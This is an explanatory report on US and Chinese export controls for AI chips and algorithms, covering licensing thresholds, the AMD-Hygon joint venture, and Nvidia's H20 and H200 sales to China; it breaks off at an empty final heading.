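# Export Controls on AI Chips and Algorithms and How They Shape AI Partnerships and Deals

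## How export licenses reach chips, know-how and algorithms

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government license. Governments long used such rules mainly for weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The United States and China now also apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of the rules, which together form the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the licensing. For AI, the US rules mostly cover the chips used to train and run models, while the Chinese rules mostly cover algorithms and other know-how. A deal that both companies want may therefore depend on officials in Washington or Beijing, who can refuse it, delay it or attach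 conditions.

### What crosses the border in a deal

The simplest deal is a sale, in which a chip or a server full of chips moves from one country to another. In a license, the owner keeps the technology and gives someone else the right to use it. The licensee may receive a copy of the code, a set of design files, or sometimes only the legal permission. In a joint venture, a company that two partners own together, the partner with the technology usually contributes designs and then keeps sending corrections, tools and people for years. The engineers' help can be the most valuable part of such a deal and the hardest for a government to see, since it may consist only of conversation.

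When an acquisition closes, the servers and staff may stay where they are, but the new owner can now tell the staff to hand over source code or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model). Many governments therefore review foreign investment as well as licensing exports. With rented computing, the chips also stay in place while a customer in another country sends data and instructions to the data center and gets back results, which can include a finished model.

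### When an item is "subject to the EAR"

US licensing starts with jurisdiction. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an item as "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, is of US origin (wherever it is now), or is made abroad but has a close enough US connection. Controlled US parts or software can create that connection. A foreign product that contains them is generally subject to the EAR if they make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries such as Iran or North Korea. For some items, any amount is enough.

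Whether an item subject to the EAR needs an export license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most things in an American shop are subject to the EAR but can go to most countries without a license.

BIS classifies items by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. The letter D marks software and E marks technology, so 3E001 includes the know-how for developing and producing a 3A090 chip. Several other entries have a paragraph ending in ".z" for products that contain a controlled chip but would otherwise fall under a different heading, such as servers that BIS classifies by their encryption functions.

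AI chips fall under the EAR mainly through the foreign direct product rule, because Nvidia and most of its rivals design their chips in the United States and pay factories in Taiwan to make them. Under this rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The version for advanced computing applies to chips and computers that meet the specifications of 3A090, 4A090 or a .z paragraph, whatever their destination. For example, if a Taiwanese factory makes an AI processor on American etching machines and ships it to Malaysia, the seller may need a US license even though the processor never enters the United States. Every leading chip factory uses American equipment and design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip in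 the world.

Export controls also cover chip designs. If a company headquartered in China uses American software to lay out a 3A090-class chip, the layout is itself subject to the EAR, and a factory abroad cannot simply accept the file and start production. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also requires contract manufacturers to presume that a logic chip made on a modern process (16/14 nanometers or finer) is a controlled data center chip. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if a qualifying manufacturer or packaging firm attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

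### How powerful a chip has to be

BIS measures a chip's power as total processing performance (TPP). Chip makers advertise operations per second, but a chip can do more operations when each one handles shorter numbers, so the speed means little without the length of the numbers in bits. TPP multiplies the two. The formula in the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations) is:

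TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A chip's total processing performance is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step computes A × B + C, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so in practice the exporter can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length.

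Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but TPP is based only on the "dense" speed, measured without that shortcut.

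A manufacturer could easily get around a limit on TPP alone by splitting a powerful design into several small chips, each under the limit, which the customer could wire together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies made with advanced (non-planar) transistors. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4. In August 2026 the limits were as follows.

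| Entry | What it covers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | The most powerful chips | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | Less powerful data center chips | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors | More than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter |

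A large new BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. None of the main changes listed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) alters these limits.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so its density does not matter. For a data center chip with a lower TPP, such as 2,000, density determines which control applies, if any. On a die of 300 square millimeters, that chip has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. On 500 square millimeters, its density is 4 and it falls under 3A090.b. On 800 square millimeters, its density is 2.5 and it falls under neither. A company can therefore, in principle, avoid the controls by using more silicon than the chip needs, which costs money but requires no secret knowledge.

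The rules are looser for gaming chips. Paragraphs .a and .b do not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker does not design or market it for data centers. Above 4,800, the exporter of such a chip may be able to use a license exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual license.

### Where the chip goes and who owns the buyer

The list of destinations that require a license has changed several times. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires a license to export advanced chips to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile concerns, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because BIS fears that chips sold there end up in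 China, but it exempts qualifying US-headquartered buyers in those five countries.

An exporter also needs a license if the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer itself is located. Otherwise a Chinese company could avoid the license requirement by buying its chips through a subsidiary in Ireland or Japan. The headquarters requirement dates from November 17, 2023. Exporters began to doubt that it still applied after a January 2025 rule moved it to a different section of the EAR and BIS announced that it would not enforce the new obligations in that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the older requirement remains in force.

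Whether a chip shipment needs a license can depend as much on who owns the buyer as on where the buyer is located. If a Chinese group buys a data center company in Japan, the next shipment of advanced chips to that company needs a license, even if its address and staff haven't changed.

The Entity List is the US list of named foreign organizations that may not receive controlled items without a license. For some of them, a footnote to the listing extends the foreign direct product rule beyond AI chips to much more ordinary electronics. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies in which one or more listed organizations together own at least 50 percent. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) then suspended this ownership rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026, so it applies again unless BIS has renewed the suspension. Unlike the headquarters test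 for chips, the rule depends on ownership shares, so it covers a firm if two listed companies each own a quarter of it.

### Know-how, publication and rented computing

BIS's rules define "export" broadly, since know-how can leave the country without passing through customs. Any transmission out of the country counts, including an email with controlled design files. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts. This is called a deemed export, and it is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US green card holders are not considered foreign persons. A release can occur through a conversation or by letting a visitor see a drawing that reveals controlled technology, so an engineer in California may need a license to explain such technology to a Chinese colleague. Know-how for 3A090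 chips is treated differently, because the license requirement for sending it to China does not extend to deemed exports.

The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A foreign employee in a US office can therefore use a program without this counting as an export, so long as the employee does not learn how it works. Companies may also keep technology on many foreign servers without this counting as an export, if they encrypt it from end to end to a set standard and do not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. However, giving someone the password requires the same authorization as the technology itself if the giver knows that the password will release controlled technology without a required license.

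The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover published technology and software, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. There are narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files that produce gun parts. Posting material on a public website counts as publishing it, as does submitting a paper to a journal with the intention that it will appear if accepted. Results of fundamental research are also outside the EAR as long as the researchers intend to publish them, but they can become subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep them to itself.

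The exclusion for published information applies however sensitive the material is. A company may need a license to teach an unpublished chip-making technique to one Chinese partner in confidence, but it could post the same technique online for every Chinese firm to read without one. The exclusion therefore favors universities and open-source developers, while export licensing most restricts the private technical cooperation involved in joint ventures and technology licensing deals.

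Export licensing also long exempted rented computing. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent abroad the chips that it could not buy. BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026 by requiring a license for chips bound for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to such companies. The BIS announcement (2026) refers to "super intelligence" (SI), the term US rules have used in place of AI since Executive Order 14434.

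### How BIS decides

An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The outcome depends largely on the review policy for the item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse by default, and the applicant has to show why its case should be different. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular chip, buyer and use without presuming an answer. They can still refuse, but companies have more reason to apply. When BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, the agency expected about 100 more applications a year.

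That policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that the exporter meets conditions on supply, security and testing. The H100, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 3,350, is below both limits. But the policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. An application to export the same chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial, as would an application to ship it into China from a third country. An exporter thus has a better chance of getting a license for a data center inside China than for a Chinese-owned one outside it, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping computing power out of China.

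BIS can also act without a general rule by informing a single company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and need a license. If officials do this orally, they must follow with written notice within two working days. A sale that was lawful at signing can therefore need a license before delivery, and the company's competitors and customers may have had no warning.

### How the US chip controls grew

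BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first of the chip rules on October 7, 2022, covering advanced chips, computers containing them, and items for supercomputers in China. Its definition of advanced chips included only those that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that definition with the current paragraphs .a and .b. In December 2024, BIS (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and new foreign direct product rules for chip-making equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest. Under it, BIS planned to require licenses for the most powerful chips almost everywhere, and for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May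 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It eased the review policy for China in January 2026, and in November it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule while tightening controls on Southeast Asia and on rented computing. Controls have expanded overall since 2022, but a company that signed a three-year supply contract at any point in that period would have seen the rules change more than once.

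### China's two tracks

Chinese law controls technology exports through two separate systems, with MOFCOM at the center of both.

China's older system treats technology as an object of trade and is based on the Foreign Trade Law of 1994 and the State Council's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, in force since 2002. The regulations define a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and list examples such as patent assignments, patent licenses, transfers of trade secrets and technical services. Even if no goods move, a Chinese company can fall under the regulations by licensing an algorithm to a foreign affiliate, contributing it to a joint venture abroad or sending engineers to adapt it.

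China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology list sensitive technologies in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the Catalogue). Companies cannot export prohibited technologies at all, and they need a license to export restricted ones. Technologies outside the Catalogue need no license under this system, but the parties must register the contract. Each entry names a technology and lists "control points", the techniques that the restriction covers, so a company has to compare its product with the wording of each point. The ministries added personalized recommendation algorithms to the restricted entries in August 2020, and proposals described in China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) would extend the controls further into AI.

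China licenses exports of restricted technology in two steps. The company first applies to its province's commerce department, which has 30 working days to review the application together with the science and technology authorities. If they approve, the company receives a letter of intent, which it needs before it can enter substantive negotiations with the foreign side and sign a contract. It then submits the signed contract to obtain the license, which normally takes another 15 working days. The contract takes effect on the date of the license. In the United States, the parties usually sign first and make completion depend on the license. On paper, at least, the Chinese process lets officials stop a deal before the two sides have agreed on a price.

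The newer system treats technology as a security risk. The Export Control Law, in force since December 1, 2020, covers military and nuclear items as well as dual-use goods, technologies and services, including technical data. MOFCOM keeps the control list for dual-use items, issues the licenses, and can place temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years. Even without temporary controls, an exporter needs a license for an unlisted item if it knows or should know that the export may endanger national security or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Like the deemed export rule, the law also applies when Chinese citizens or organizations provide controlled items to foreigners, even if nothing crosses the border. MOFCOM can also restrict named foreign buyers, much as BIS does with the Entity List.

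For algorithms, the Catalogue has so far mattered more than the Export Control Law, which MOFCOM has used most visibly for materials that chip makers need, such as gallium, germanium and rare earths.

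## The AMD and Hygon chip-design joint venture

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors and pays other firms to make them. In February 2016 it formed a joint venture with a Chinese holding company, Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), to develop server chips for the Chinese market. AMD contributed designs, patents and engineering help, and THATIC provided the money. The United States had no export rule aimed at AI chips at the time, and AMD maintained that it didn't need a license. Three years later BIS put THATIC and both of the venture's companies on the Entity List. The listing stopped further transfers, but THATIC, now called Hygon, kept what it had already received.

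### Two companies and a $293 million license

AMD's processors use x86, the set of basic instructions for which most server software is written. A Chinese x86 chip was valuable mainly because it could run this software unchanged. Intel created x86, and very few other companies have the right to use it. *China Calling* (Smith, 2016) described THATIC as an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body, and reported that AMD would supply x86 and system-on-chip designs and significant engineering resources.

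The venture consisted of two companies in Chengdu. According to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2016), a quarterly report to US regulators, AMD held a majority of one and a minority of the other, and received both stakes in exchange for patents. AMD's filings give no percentages, but WikiChip's *THATIC* puts AMD's share of the first company, Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology, at 51 percent and THATIC's at 49 percent. THATIC held the majority of the second, Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, which designed the server chips. The usual explanation for the split is AMD's patent agreement with Intel, which lets AMD use x86 in companies it controls but limits what it can pass to others.

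AMD licensed its designs to the venture for about $293 million, payable over several years as the venture reached milestones, plus a royalty on sales. AMD had no duty to fund the venture's losses. The money mattered to AMD, which lost $446 million in the first nine months of 2016 even after booking $57 million from the license. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2019) records that the partners added a development and intellectual property agreement in March 2017, also with a royalty.

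### Why AMD held that it needed no license

In a statement on June 27, 2019, AMD said that it had briefed the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies starting in 2015, and that none had objected. It said Commerce had told it, before it transferred any technology, that the designs were not restricted. AMD added that the designs performed worse than other processors already on the market. Tom's Hardware printed the full statement in *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*.

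Fortune (2019) reported AMD as saying that Commerce had "approved" the technology for sharing, which is stronger than the wording of the statement. The difference matters because BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as limits on who may use the technology, and punish a company that breaks them, whereas a company can proceed without such conditions if officials tell it that it needs no license.

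The statement was a reply to a Wall Street Journal article published the same day. The Journal reported that Pentagon officials had tried to get AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks, and that AMD had refused, arguing that the committee had no jurisdiction over joint ventures. Current and former security officials also told the newspaper that AMD had structured the venture to sidestep US rules, according to CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations*. The Journal reported that Commerce officials wrote to AMD in June 2017 that they suspected a breach of export controls, and that AMD replied that it was complying.

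These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agency can tell a company in 2015 that a technology is unrestricted and then worry in 2017 about what the company is doing with it. Officials can also dislike a deal without the legal power to stop it. BIS acted against AMD's partner and did not publicly charge AMD with a violation.

### The 2019 Entity List action

On June 24, 2019, BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added five Chinese organizations to the list. One was Sugon, a supercomputer maker that had publicly acknowledged military customers and was helping to lead China's work on exascale machines, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. Sugon was the majority owner of THATIC, which owned large parts of the two Chengdu companies. BIS listed THATIC and both Chengdu companies because it believed these ownership links created a significant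 risk that the three companies would act against US interests. It did not accuse the venture of misusing AMD's designs. The fifth organization, a military computing institute in Wuxi, had no stated tie to AMD.

The listing required a license for everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary office software, with a presumption of denial and no license exceptions. The restriction applied to suppliers anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. AMD therefore needed a license to send a technical file to a company in which it held a majority stake. Only shipments already on their way on the day of the listing could proceed under the old rules. An interagency committee can add a name to the list by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one.

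AMD said it had restricted trade with the listed companies and taken steps to prevent technology transfers. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, had already told Tom's Hardware that AMD was not licensing further designs to the venture. AMD's partner therefore had Zen, the processor design that AMD launched in 2017, but not Zen 2, which was about to go on sale.

Payments to AMD from the venture continued. The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to a listed company but does not forbid them to collect royalties on technology they delivered earlier. AMD (2023) reported $97 million from a milestone and royalties in the first nine months of 2022 and $28 million in royalties in the same period of 2023, and it still held shares in both Chengdu companies. The joint-venture note in AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2025 no longer mentions them. AMD's company-wide licensing gains were $34 million in 2023, $48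 million in 2024 and $67 million in 2025. AMD does not name the payer, but the venture accounted for most of the 2023 figure, so the later growth may well reflect Hygon's rising sales.

### What Hygon built afterwards

Hygon kept developing its processors without AMD's newer designs. In June 2026 it presented server processors with up to 128 cores and 512 threads, according to *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026). A core is a separate processing unit, and a thread is a stream of instructions that a core runs. AMD's first Zen server chips had at most 32 cores, with two threads each. Hygon's new chip runs four threads per core, which Zen cannot do, so its engineers must have changed the design substantially.

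Hygon also sells AI accelerators, which it calls deep computing units. Neither the 2016 announcement nor AMD's descriptions of the venture mention accelerators. CFi.CN's *海光信息CPU+DCU双轮驱动 国产算力放量加速* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, reports that Hygon has adapted its accelerators to more than 400 AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen3. A later summary, CFi.CN's *海光信息全栈AI算力爆发 DCU适配头部大模型* (2026), adds the newer models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Tencent Hy4, and mentions a high-speed chip-to-chip link that Hygon developed itself. Adaptation shows that a model runs on the chip, but not that it runs as fast or as cheaply as it would on an Nvidia chip. The accelerators do have customers, including the cloud provider UCloud, which began to offer them in August, according to TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026).

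Hygon's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 9.1 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion), up 66.5 percent from a year earlier, and its net profit was 1.8 billion yuan. Revenue growth over the first nine months was lower, at 57.6 percent, and Li (2026), in *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand*, reported that the company's share price had slumped 51 percent. Hygon is a profitable company of moderate size. By comparison, AMD's data center business alone took in $16.6 billion in 2025.

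### Did the venture give China lasting skill?

Robert Spalding, a retired brigadier general who had served on the National Security Council staff, told the Journal that AMD had handed over "the keys to the kingdom". Critics such as Spalding argue that a partner who works through a modern processor design with its makers can then design the next one alone. AMD answered that the venture did not involve its high-performance chips, and that it had put protections in place against the partner reverse engineering the designs to develop future generations.

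Hygon's record since 2019 fits the critics' prediction better than AMD's assurance. Hygon has released new processors for seven years without new designs from AMD, and their ability to run x86 software remains a selling point. But this record doesn't establish how much of Hygon's design skill came from AMD. Chinese engineers could also have learned from other employers, open-source designs and published research, and China had a second source of x86 technology in Zhaoxin, a venture between the Shanghai government and the Taiwanese chip designer VIA. Nobody has published a comparison of Hygon's current cores with Zen that would settle the question.

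BIS acted after AMD had delivered the first design but before its partner had any claim on the second, so the listing could limit how much more Hygon learned from AMD but could not undo what it had already learned. If a rule had required a license in 2016, officials could have decided whether to allow the transfer before the design left California.

### Engineering help as a transfer: Nvidia and DeepSeek

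AMD promised engineering support in its contract. Chip sellers also routinely give such help so that customers get good results from their products. This kind of help became a political issue in January 2026, when John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), alleged in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia engineers had helped the Chinese AI company DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains".

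Moolenaar based the allegation on documents that Nvidia had given the committee. According to the passages he quoted, the gains came from an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and DeepSeek had trained its V3 model in 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. That equals 2,000 chips running continuously for about 58 days. The H800 was one of the chips Nvidia made for China with slower chip-to-chip links, and BIS restricted it in 2023. In Moolenaar's view, Nvidia's help undermined the controls by letting DeepSeek get nearly frontier performance from weaker chips.

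The passages he quoted do not show what Nvidia's engineers contributed. Both appear almost word for word in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, where they describe DeepSeek's own work, and an Nvidia employee may have copied them into an internal summary. Other documents the committee has might show what Nvidia's engineers did.

Nvidia replied that it would be nonsensical for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. 3DTested noted that Nvidia did not address the letter's specific claims.

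On the public facts, Nvidia probably did not need a license for this help. Moolenaar did not name a rule that Nvidia had broken, and he wrote that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as a legitimate commercial partner. Advice on making a training program run faster on chips the customer already has generally falls outside the controls on developing and producing AI chips, unless the adviser reveals unpublished details of the chip's design. A separate rule requires Americans to get a license before they knowingly support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China, even if nothing they provide is controlled. Moolenaar wrote that Chinese military bodies later adopted DeepSeek's models, but whether that rule applies depends on what Nvidia knew when it gave the help.

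Moolenaar recommended stricter checks on who uses American chips in China and limits on Chinese AI models in the United States. Neither measure would require a license for engineering support.

### One joint lab, step by step

Suppose an American chip designer and a Shanghai AI company open a joint lab in Shanghai to tune AI models for the American company's data center chip, which falls under 3A090, and to plan the chip's successor. The table shows when the American company needs a license, first with an ordinary Chinese partner and then with one on the BIS Entity List.

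| Step | Ordinary partner | Listed partner |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping the chips to Shanghai | Yes | Yes, and for ordinary equipment too |
| Emailing the chip's design files | Yes | Yes, and for any other unpublished technology subject to the EAR |
| Showing the design to the partner's engineer in California | Probably, if the engineer will take the knowledge back | Yes |
| Publishing a joint paper | No | No |
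| Advising by video call | Only if the call reveals controlled technology | If the call reveals any unpublished technology subject to the EAR |

The visit by the partner's engineer is the hardest step to classify. The exemption for deemed exports of AI chip know-how lets the American company employ a Chinese citizen on the design in California without a license. But the company knows that the visiting engineer will return to Shanghai and use the knowledge there, which makes sharing it an ordinary export to China. A careful company would treat the visit like an email to the partner. The exemption doesn't cover a video call either, because the listener is already in China, so even briefly showing a slide can be an export.

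Neither the paper nor drafts that the authors intend to publish need a license. But if the company's lawyers cut a design detail from the draft to keep that detail secret, the company may need a license to discuss it with the co-authors in Shanghai.

Companies manage these risks with a technology control plan, a written set of rules for who may see what. It usually begins with an inventory that lists the export classification of each file and machine. The company then checks the citizenship and employer of everyone on the project, stores controlled files separately and logs access to them, escorts visitors, and has a compliance officer review slides before a call. Staff sign the plan, and the company audits it. BIS can also make such a plan a condition of a license.

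A firewall goes further and divides the work. In the joint lab, the Shanghai team could tune models using only the chip's public manuals, while a California team designed the successor and received test results from Shanghai without sending designs back. This works well when the partner only needs to use the chip, but it would have suited the AMD venture badly. THATIC was paying to develop its own processors, and its engineers could not do that without understanding the design.

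## Nvidia's H20 and H200 sales to China

When BIS cut off further transfers, AMD's partner kept the designs it had already received. A company that buys finished chips depends on its supplier for longer, because it needs new chips every few years and cannot easily copy the old ones. Officials can therefore tighten or loosen control with each shipment, and since 2022 they have done both with sales to China by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips.

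Nvidia first sold China chips weakened enough to need no export license. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for one of these, the H20. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, in return for a 25 percent payment. By the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Most had not reached mainland China by November, largely because the Chinese government held them back.

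### How the H20 fit under the limits

Nvidia developed the H20 after BIS tightened its chip limits in October 2023. The chip performs about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. That is about 1 percent below 2,400, where the controls on less powerful data center chips begin.

The H20 also had to stay below the density limit, which is 3.2 for a data center chip of this power. Nvidia built the H20 on the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100 and disabled or slowed much of the computing hardware. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. A smaller die would have been cheaper to make, but a chip of the same speed would have exceeded the limit on any die under 740 square millimeters.

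Measured by TPP, the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's computing power. But its memory is faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350, and neither limit took memory into account. To write each word fragment for a single user, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, so the H20 can read it about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. The H100 is faster when a chip serves many users at once or trains a model, because arithmetic then takes more of the time. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running finished models.

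### The April 2025 license requirement and the 15 percent payment

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice, and that it took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Nvidia (2026) reported in a quarterly filing in August 2026 that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government changed the test for Nvidia by direct notice, without changing the published TPP limits, after Nvidia had spent money on a design that met the old test exactly.

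In July Nvidia said US officials had assured it of licenses. John Moolenaar, a House committee chairman, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, Wccftech reported. The administration went ahead in August and announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds.

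Officials never put this arrangement into a regulation. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no rule requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also warned in a filing that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation.

The US Constitution forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than use of the port. Nvidia and AMD's payment of 15 percent of revenue is likewise based on the value of sales rather than a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's licensing, also forbids fees for processing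 or considering a license application. The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, though a court might give that little weight if they could not get a license otherwise. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue, but they also wanted the licenses.

The arrangement raised little money because Nvidia sold about $60 million worth of H20s under its new licenses, and the government's 15 percent share of that is about $9 million. At the sales pace of early 2025, the share would have been about $690 million a quarter. Nvidia attributes the low sales to Chinese restrictions.

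### What the January 2026 rule requires

According to JD Supra, Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The decision followed a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. BIS implemented the change through its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review.

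The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, but its memory is only about 20 percent faster. A Chinese buyer who switched from the H20 to the H200 would therefore gain far more for training models than for running them. BIS set the export ceiling just above AMD's chip.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
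| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 |

A chip below the ceiling must also be on sale in the United States. The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.

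The rule also caps volume. As BIS describes it in the introduction, a product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The binding text applies the same percentage to total TPP, which gives the same limit for a single model because every unit has the same TPP. A company that had shipped 1 million units to American customers, for example, could export up to 500,000. The count starts when the product first shipped to US customers, so an older chip with large American sales has a high cap, while a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have almost no allowance.

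An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export. It may choose samples from each batch, and it checks computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links to other chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fee. Testing can catch a chip that is more powerful than its license allows, but it does not affect where the chip ends up.

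The customer checks are meant to address that risk. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that nobody on the Entity List will receive them or use them remotely. It also describes the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers, and lists intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS promises routine checks of the certifications, but the rule does not require an inspection of the Chinese data center.

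### How the 25 percent payment became a tariff

The administration collects the 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and would normally have no reason to take this route. But Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that case-by-case review is open only to exports from the United States, and the chips must also be tested there.

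A licensed H200 must therefore enter the United States, where the importer owes a 25 percent tariff. The administration introduced the tariff alongside the rule and used the same performance thresholds for both, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The tariff's legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

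Collecting the payment as an import tariff avoids the most obvious constitutional objection, because the ban on export taxes does not cover imports. It also gives the payment a published legal basis, which the 15 percent arrangement lacked. But the chips enter the country only because the export license requires it, and they leave again after testing. A challenger could argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, and could also question how chips that leave within weeks threaten national security as imports.

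Nvidia reported in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers and did not expect to, so Nvidia has borne the cost so far.

### How Beijing held back purchases

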